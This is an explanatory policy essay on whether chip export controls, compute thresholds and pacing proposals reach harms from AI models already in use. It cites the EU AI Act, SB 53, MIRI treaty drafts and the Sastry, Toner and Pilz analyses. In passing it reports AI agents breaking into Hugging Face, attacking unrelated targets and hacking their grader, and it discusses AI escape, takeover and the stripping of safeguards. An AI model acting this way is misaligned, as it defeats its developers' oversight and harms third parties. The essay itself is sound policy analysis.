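# Whether Controls on Chips and Frontier Training Reach Harms from AI Already in Use

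## From chips to deployed AI: what each control can touch

Governments can restrict artificial intelligence before anyone uses it by limiting who buys advanced chips, and by setting requirements for or prohibiting the very large computing runs that produce the most capable models, known as frontier models. These are upstream controls because they apply to the development of AI. Downstream measures apply to its use, and include fraud law, rules for employers who screen applicants with software, and banks' checks on suspicious transfers.

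Companies have already built AI models into their products, customers rent them through the cloud, and anyone with an internet connection can download some of them for free. People disagree about whether controls on chips and training can do anything about the harm these existing models cause. Part of the disagreement is about when in a model's life each control acts.

### From factory to user

Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips at a time. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why these chips appeal to regulators. A handful of firms dominate their design, their fabrication and the lithography machines that print their circuits. Chips are also physical objects, so sellers can withhold them and officials can count them. Governments with jurisdiction over these firms can therefore forbid sales. They have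 less control after delivery, because someone must then find a chip before anyone can act on it.

The buyer installs the chips in a data centre and links them into a cluster. A large cluster draws a lot of power and is hard to hide. Its owner decides whose work runs on it, and a cloud company that rents out the machines can turn a customer away or, if the law requires it, report one.

The next stage is training, which gives a model its abilities. The developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. For a language model, the examples are text split into trillions of small units. Training uses more computing power, or compute, than any other part of development. The developer can stop the run at any time, the data centre's owner can cut it off, and a government with the legal authority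 can order either of them to end it.

Training produces a file of weights, which would work just as well if someone dismantled the cluster the next day. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with trained models, which are easy to share and can be copied without taking anything away from people who already have them.

A model can cause harm even if its developer keeps the file in-house. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main repository for downloadable models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes the company's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. A rule that applied only once a model went on sale would not yet have covered that model.

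Running a finished model to get outputs, called inference, also takes chips, though one user's requests need far fewer than training did. Who owns those chips depends on how the developer releases the model.

A hosted model stays on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company. Users send requests through a web page or a programming interface and get outputs back, but they have no access to the weights. The host can refuse a request, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Users can still sometimes get around a hosted model's safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, or weaken them through the host's own customisation tools.

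An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), is the US government's main study of such releases. It describes the control a developer gives up by releasing weights. Downloaders can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on data they choose, to remove its safeguards, and then share the altered version. They can run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use. The developer also cannot recall the model. A repository can delete its copy, but people who already have the file can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down.

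*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". It doubts that licence terms can make up for this, and mentions allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it. However, NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which limits downloaders' freedom because the operators can receive legal demands.

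The last stage consists of products and their users. The provider of a hosted model can quickly cut off a company that uses it to build a tutoring app or run a phone-scam operation, but a company that has downloaded a model's weights can't be cut off this way. The remaining controls at this stage are the powers that courts, banks, platforms, employers and the police have over conduct, which work the same way whichever model the product uses.

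### The main upstream controls

Chip export controls ban sales of advanced chips to buyers in particular countries, or require a licence for them. They reduce what a buyer can train and run in the future, but they do not remove chips that have already arrived or weights already trained. Buyers also get around the controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes congressional hearings in December 2026 at which lawmakers pressed Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of it. A buyer can also rent chips in a third country, a route that a 2026 US rule addresses.

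Compute thresholds are amounts of training compute above which legal duties begin. They are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a figure still in the official text on 27 July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of a leading data-centre chip of 2023, would need more than 300 years to reach that total. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about twelve days. Above the threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a model with systemic risk, which brings heavier duties such as testing and incident reporting. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in that class because of its capabilities or impact.

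The threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 gives the Commission the power to amend the threshold and directs it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

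California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models. The state's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, but only the Legislature can change the 10^26 figure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

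Neither law forbids training above its threshold, so a developer that meets its duties may train as large a model as it can pay for. Both laws also deal with how a model was made much more than with what people later do with it. California's legislators acknowledged the gap this leaves in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that another law may then be needed.

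Reporting duties oblige a developer to tell a government about a large training run or its results. In the EU, under the Article 52 text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk condition, or of learning that a model will meet it, so the notice can reach the Commission while the run is still going. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The United States had reporting duties for advanced developers under a 2023 executive order, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Most current American duties come from the states, and they fall on developers alone. *Toward a Federal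 Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), contrasts California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed and would also have bound the companies that supply the compute.

Licensing goes further because the developer must wait for permission. The United States has developed something similar without a statute. In July 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a nearly finished scheme for government review before release, which was nominally voluntary, though with some doubt about whether it really was. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

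Bills in Congress would put this on a legal footing, but none had become law at the start of December 2026. As Hashim and colleagues explain, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, by which point the weights already exist. The draft SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development, letting a federal body limit how fast a developer's models gain capability or the inputs used to make them, which could include compute. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. California's government published recommendations on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They include independent testing during and after training, a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. A shutdown order would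 work well on a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it would stop only the copies the developer runs.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The worry that regulation comes too early or too late predates AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still steer it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which way. By the time the effects are clear, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who respond to AI too soon may entrench policies that do not work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

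In Collingridge's account, a technology passes once from being easy to change to being entrenched. AI may be different, because each new generation of models needs a new training run that somebody can still influence. The chance to steer future training may therefore remain open after today's applications have become entrenched. This claim is somewhat plausible, since offices that depend on a chatbot do not thereby depend on a model ten times larger, and the chips for the larger one still come from a few factories. But entrenched products can also make future training harder to steer. Their revenue pays for the next cluster, and a developer can swap a new hosted model into thousands of products in an afternoon, so the next model enters an established market. Each run also brings back the ignorance that Collingridge associated with young technologies, since nobody knows quite what a model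 will be able to do until it exists. Even if the claim is entirely right, it applies only to models that have not been trained yet.

### If no larger training run took place

A thought experiment helps to separate the harms. Suppose that, from tomorrow, no developer anywhere carried out a training run larger than the largest one so far. Existing models would stay in service, open weights would stay on people's disks, and developers could still do smaller runs and fine-tune what they had. Compliance is perfect, which it would not be in life. The supposition is therefore generous to controls on training: a harm that would survive this freeze would also survive any weaker limit on the size of runs. (It does not settle what chip controls could do by making inference scarcer, which is a separate matter.)

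The freeze would make no difference to harms that need only what existing models can do. These include telephone fraud using cloned voices, sexual deepfakes of real people, a biased program that sorts job applications, and a companion chatbot that deepens a lonely teenager's dependence on it. Such harms might still become more common as more people took up the tools, or rarer if a downstream measure worked. California has separate laws on deepfakes, fraud, privacy and companion chatbots, and those would matter just as much after the freeze as before.

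Other harms would continue but stop getting worse, because their severity depends on how capable the best models are, and the freeze would hold that roughly constant. A likely example is the search for unknown software flaws, where attackers would keep the help they have now but not get the extra help a larger model might have given them.

That description is only approximate. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the things that weaken control through compute, and better algorithms produce a more capable model from a training run of the same size. A harm can also worsen even if the most advanced models stop improving, because an ability that only a few hosted models have today may appear in models that anyone can download. Researchers have measured how long this takes. A freeze on the size of training runs would therefore slow the growth of these harms, but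 whether it would stop that growth depends on what developers could still achieve under the limit.

The remaining harms could not occur, because they require an ability that no existing model has and only a larger training run could supply. The clearest candidate is an AI escaping human control and continuing to evade it against determined opposition. An AI that designs its own successors without human help might be another, although improved methods on existing clusters could perhaps produce one. A weapon made with the help of a small specialised model would not qualify. Sastry and colleagues warn that narrow models with dangerous capabilities may need little compute, so such a model could come from a run far below any threshold.

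Not all of the gravest dangers are still hypothetical. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. When the Legislature passed that definition in 2025, most of it described things that had not happened. A year later, the Carnegie report listed some once-hypothetical risks as documented, because models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation. As far as anyone has reported, the break-in at Hugging Face came nowhere near the statute's thresholds. But the models that did it already exist, and a freeze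 on larger training runs would not remove them.

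## The case that controls on chips and training still govern the gravest risks

Supporters of upstream controls can accept that no limit on training removes a model that already exists. Their case concerns outcomes that would need a model nobody has trained yet, and it goes like this:

1. The worst outcomes require abilities that no released model has.
2. Those abilities will come from very large training runs.
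3. Very large training runs need hardware that is scarce and hard to hide.
4. Governments that restrict the hardware can therefore still prevent the worst outcomes.

The evidence about hardware is the strongest part of this case. The claim about what released models lack was almost self-evident in 2024, but it is much less certain at the end of 2026 because developers now use their models to help build the next ones.

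The gravest risks here are those that humanity might not survive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, wars that AI provokes, and attacks by people who use AI as a tool. They think it might not survive if superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, permanently took control away from people. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which expects that result from anything like current methods. Other researchers are less sure but still worried. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans on every task.

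### Why large runs matter

Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar improved much more slowly, doubling about every two years. Developers made up the difference by buying many more chips.

They did so because it worked. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which relate a model's error at its training task (for a language model, predicting the next word) to its size and the compute and data used to train it. The relation is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation above 95% between training compute and scores on standard benchmarks.

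These scaling laws describe average error, though, and a particular ability can appear suddenly. A regulator who knows the size of a planned run can predict that the model will be better than the last one, but not whether it will be able to design a virus. A correlation between compute and ability in past models also doesn't show that a dangerous ability will always need a huge run, since better algorithms keep lowering the compute required.

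### Four properties of compute

If large training runs are the source of the danger, a government needs a way to find and stop them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute suits this purpose better than data, algorithms or researchers, because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few companies make the chips.

Frontier clusters are detectable because of their size. By the paper's estimate, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. Only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. An owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing.

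Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one customer's work also can't do anyone else's. Published algorithms have neither property. Sastry and colleagues recall the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method.

Officials can quantify compute in a way that nobody can quantify a research team's talent. They can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. An inspector who knows what chips are in a building can work out how large a training run they could support.

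The supply chain for advanced AI chips is concentrated at several points. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the main type of data-centre chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access to them can't quickly replace them.

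Sastry and colleagues don't think rules on deployment are enough for the most severe risks, because a finished model is much harder to detect or measure. Officials would struggle to find every copy, and thieves could take weights that a developer never meant to release. The damage may also depend little on how widely the model is used. One private copy could design a pathogen, and an uncontrolled model could do harm from inside the company that made it. Sastry and colleagues still expect any serious regime to include deployment rules, and they concede that control through compute will work less well on small deployments, especially when the weights are public.

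### A ban on large runs that leaves existing models alone

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still stop frontier development if they came to believe it was too dangerous. Peter Barnett, one of the MIRI researchers behind the draft agreement, uses its design. States would prohibit training above a compute threshold and move all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory and fit hardware monitors to detect prohibited training. They would also restrict research that could make the threshold useless, and let their rivals verify all these measures.

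Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban would begin at a tenth of the compute that brings extra duties in the EU and a hundredth of California's threshold. Two open-weight models that people have already downloaded, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), exceed the proposed limit. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen chips performing 10^15 operations a second each would have to run at full speed for about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

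Barnett would let people go on running existing models because he judges that they are not catastrophically dangerous. He also expects this to require people to give up less and to make restraint easier to accept politically. So even this regime, far stricter than any law in force, would leave the harms of existing models to downstream measures.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that it would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. A reader who puts the chance of catastrophe far below 10% could reasonably reject the agreement.

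### Thousands of chips to train, a few to run

The regime concentrates on training because training a frontier model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. Barnett writes that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Serving millions of customers takes a great many chips, and Sastry and colleagues note that most AI compute goes to inference, but somebody with one harmful purpose may need only one copy.

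A government can act most easily before a model is trained. Afterwards, it would have to watch every cluster that could run the model, including small ones. Even if the developer deleted the model, it could not prove to a rival state that every copy was gone, because an ordinary training run spreads the weights across many chips and saves checkpoints along the way.

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop another model that could. He includes models that someone could modify to do either. He lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' option of restraint, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

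| Area | What could happen | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread so widely that governments cannot find them | Difficult to reverse |
| Hardware | Chip production spreads beyond a few traceable factories | Difficult |
| Hardware | Chip owners defeat the monitoring | Reversible |
| Thresholds | Developers learn to train large models across many small clusters | Difficult |
| Thresholds | Better algorithms bring dangerous models under the threshold | Almost impossible |
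| Thresholds | New methods, or longer running of finished models, replace large training runs | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Models | A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Models | Its weights become public | Almost impossible |
| Models | Someone releases a model that can run and spread without human help | Almost impossible |
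| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or the public wants more of it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |
| Politics | States refuse international inspection | Reversible |
| Politics | States fail to deter or punish violations | Reversible |
| Politics | More countries become important, or the US and China go to war | Difficult |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement. Everything that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involves ideas or weights, which people can copy. By contrast, governments can in principle track down smuggled chips or change their minds about inspections.

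The developments also make one another worse. A better algorithm is a bigger threat when many chips are missing, because more people can use it unobserved. Barnett says that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but he doesn't find this very reassuring, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world total that is.

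He also argues that governments may not recognise the point of no return until after they have passed it. No one knows how many stray chips would be too many, and no one knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends modest steps now. Governments could require new chips to report their location and steer small buyers towards renting chips in the cloud. They could also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, make developers report capabilities and incidents, and begin exchanging information with China. Most of these steps would be useful even to a government that never intended to ban anything. The weakness in this reasoning is that uncertainty about the point of no return is an equally good reason to act in any year, so it doesn't help a government decide when to move from preparation to an actual halt.

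### Treating chips like uranium

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's AI chief, reach similar conclusions about chips from a different strategy. They expect mutual threats of sabotage, rather than a treaty, to deter the United States and China from reckless AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Terrorists and small hostile states are harder to deter, so the strategy against them is nonproliferation, which has three parts.

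Under "compute security", governments would "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need licences that name each recipient, and officers would visit buyers to check that the chips were still there. Inspectors would also confirm that obsolete chips had been destroyed. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could shut the chip down if someone moved it to an unauthorised country.

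"Information security" covers the weights and the research behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect these against terrorists and disloyal employees, but think it implausible that companies could keep out a superpower's spies. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about publication, which they regard as irreversible, and propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. "AI security" applies to models that companies host, and includes training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities before giving them access to sensitive capabilities.

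Only the first of these is an upstream control, and the comparison with uranium shows why the other two are necessary. Every additional bomb needs more uranium, so a state that controls uranium can limit how many weapons exist. Controlling chips can limit who trains a model, but it does much less to limit how many people eventually run it, because each additional copy needs only a file and a few chips. The policy researcher Helen Toner has replied that nonproliferation cannot contain a given AI capability permanently.

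### Loss of control

An AI that escapes its developers and resists every attempt to stop it remains hypothetical. The closest incident so far is the break-in at Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that milder incidents have happened at his company too.

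The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same misalignment, meaning the same tendency to act against its developers' intentions. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

If he is right, models already misbehave and only the capability is missing, so controls on the next generation of models would still matter a great deal. But his time frame is one executive's forecast, and it doesn't establish that the missing capability has to come from a larger training run. Developers might get it by training existing models further or by running them for longer on each task.

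### How much AI research AI already does

The other grave risk that seems to depend on new models is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. If that process ran without people, it could outpace any attempt to understand or control the results.

The most detailed public measure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated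 the results on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" a task if it did most of it from high-level instructions while people supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making the whole go a quarter faster, if progress depends on the parts that people still do. The ratings also come from the same family of models whose contribution they measure, so they may be generous. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for generous grading to explain, unless the grading changed over that time.

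Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also describes recursive self-improvement as a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than replacing the scientists.

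Some outsiders distrust all such announcements. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". If he is right, upstream controls have more time to work than their supporters fear. The case for these controls is more at risk if the companies' claims are true.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

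Amodei believes that AI is speeding up its own development, and he concluded that developers should slow the frontier without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. He has also called for keeping export controls on chips. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies three bills for restraining China that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

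Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. It also put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The announcement, reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

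The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of these steps. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic would lose so little time because its research would continue during the delay.

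Waiting periods do better in the group's model. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A general rule of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the same model to superintelligence and finds a delay of about four months. During the wait, researchers would keep using the best model already in service, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

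Restricting the compute that companies spend on research has a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose having auditors verify how each company uses its chips and capping the share that goes to improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. They think this would probably still be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

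All these numbers come from one group's modelling and have wide uncertainty, so the ranking of the proposals deserves more trust than the number of days. The figure of 2 to 3 days is also a poor guide to the effect of a ban like the one Barnett describes, because it is for one company that postponed one run and kept its researchers at work. It does suggest that control over the largest runs is weak unless it also covers the experiments between them, which is why both Barnett and Scher's group include limits on research.

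OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting results instead of inputs. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level of "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. This limit would catch a company that used a better algorithm to get more from the same chips, which a FLOP threshold would miss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would welcome the limit but warn that developers could game the measure. Pachocki notes that perplexity doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining.

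Other critics find the approach too timid. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, respond to the fear that China would overtake by arguing that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

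### When the researcher is a file

Barnett himself raises the most serious objection to relying on control over training. If someone released a model that was good at AI research, people could run many copies of it to search for better algorithms. This search would require only inference, which his regime permits. They could then use what they found to train a stronger model with less compute, and the stronger model could continue the search. Each round would need less hardware than the last, until a dangerous training run could fit on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

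Restrictions on research would fail as well. Scher and colleagues think governments could verify such restrictions partly because so few people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments can interview that many people and notice if a group of them disappears into a secret project, but they can't do this with copies of a downloaded model.

Scarce hardware would still slow the process down, because new algorithms need testing and tests use chips. Barnett also points out that a model that becomes dangerous only when run at great length may need a large cluster, which the authorities would already be monitoring. An amateur with sixteen chips would work more slowly than a laboratory with a hundred thousand, but that only affects how long the control lasts.

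He accepts the objection and concludes that governments must act before anyone trains such a model. Scher and colleagues agree that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". Once such a system exists, restraining its use would depend on monitoring inference, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

The reply is consistent, but it makes the whole case depend on the date. Barnett's regime leaves existing models running because he considers them safe enough, yet his definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that can substantially help develop another. A model that leads a quarter of the research at a frontier company may already fit that definition, depending on what "substantially" means. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure whether a model is capable enough to set off dangerous development by itself.

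If Claude does fit, governments have missed his deadline, but they have not yet lost all control. Claude is a hosted model, so a government could still order Anthropic to limit what it uses Claude for. Such an order would not work with an equally capable open-weight model.

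## The case that these controls buy time for defence

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments can delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities but not prevent it. She expects every such capability to eventually reach models that anyone can download. On this view, the value of the controls depends on what defenders get done during the delay.

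Toner responds to the nonproliferation strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. She agrees with them that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that terrorists will try, and that society is not ready for attacks that could kill thousands or millions of people. She disagrees that the only solution is to prevent most people from having such models indefinitely. She thinks that would restrict freedom and still fail.

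### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Her reason is that training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching what an earlier model could do keeps getting cheaper.

Toner therefore separates two policy aims. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most advanced at the time. For example, a government that wants to know how fast developers are approaching human-level AI can watch a few very large clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. As that ability takes less computing power, officials have to watch more and more people. Toner says that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

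She adapts the comparison with uranium by imagining that engineers kept finding ways to build a bomb from less of it. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI has developed in this way, unlike nuclear technology.

A control that suits one aim can therefore be useless for the other. Toner thinks chip export controls can realistically reduce the number of organisations able to build frontier clusters but can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. She also doubts that chip firmware would be useful against terrorists, though she thinks it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement.

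The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. When Toner questions people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds that they worry about an AI takeover at least as much as about terrorism. Many of them only want developers to hold back open releases by a year or two. She suspects they talk about terrorism because it sounds more respectable than an AI takeover.

### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

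*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same pattern with a simple formula. If a developer spends i dollars on training compute, the money buys f_h(i) operations. The function f_a gives the performance that those operations produce, so the model's performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)). Cheaper chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so the same money produces a better model each year.

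When it takes less money to reach a given level of performance, more developers can reach it (the "access effect"). Every developer who keeps spending the same amount, including the richest, also gets a better model (the "performance effect").

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall very fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for this about every nine months, while chip performance per dollar doubled every two years. Together, these rates would reduce $1,000 to about $6 over four years, close to the actual fall. At the same rates, a $100 million training run would cost about $600,000 four years later. Costs for language models may fall at a different rate, but even a much slower fall would defeat a control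 that had to last for decades.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate how a capability spreads by imagining a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each spending a constant amount. A model gains "Capability X" once it reaches a certain level of performance. The large investor reaches that level after one round of efficiency improvements, the company after two and the individual after three. By then the large investor is far beyond X and may have found another dangerous capability that nobody else has.

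Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions. Large investors have raised their spending and stopped publishing many of their methods, which widens their lead. Others can catch up on tasks where useful performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, leaving the leaders little room to improve. Smaller developers may not need to catch up to train narrow models, which can take far less compute. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

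The most important assumption for chip controls is that people can use only the models they train themselves. If a developer publishes the weights of a model with Capability X, an individual gets X immediately, however expensive the model was to train. Chip controls can then delay that individual only by delaying the developers who publish weights.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly see what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, which may be before any model can do it. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

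Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay its end with limited restrictions on the spread of a capability. She approves of the existing practice in which developers keep the most advanced models private and comparable open-weight models follow months or years later. The second is to start the buffer earlier with better forecasting. For example, companies can run "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

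Chip controls lengthen the buffer if they slow the developers who are behind. The effect of limits on the largest training runs depends on which developers they slow. If they slow only the leaders, defenders have less time with a better model than anyone else's. Pilz and colleagues warn that the gap could narrow in this way if leading developers put safety before capability. If the followers depend on the leaders, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue Chinese companies do, limits would delay everybody. Defenders would then have more time before attackers got the capability, but only weaker models to use in the meantime.

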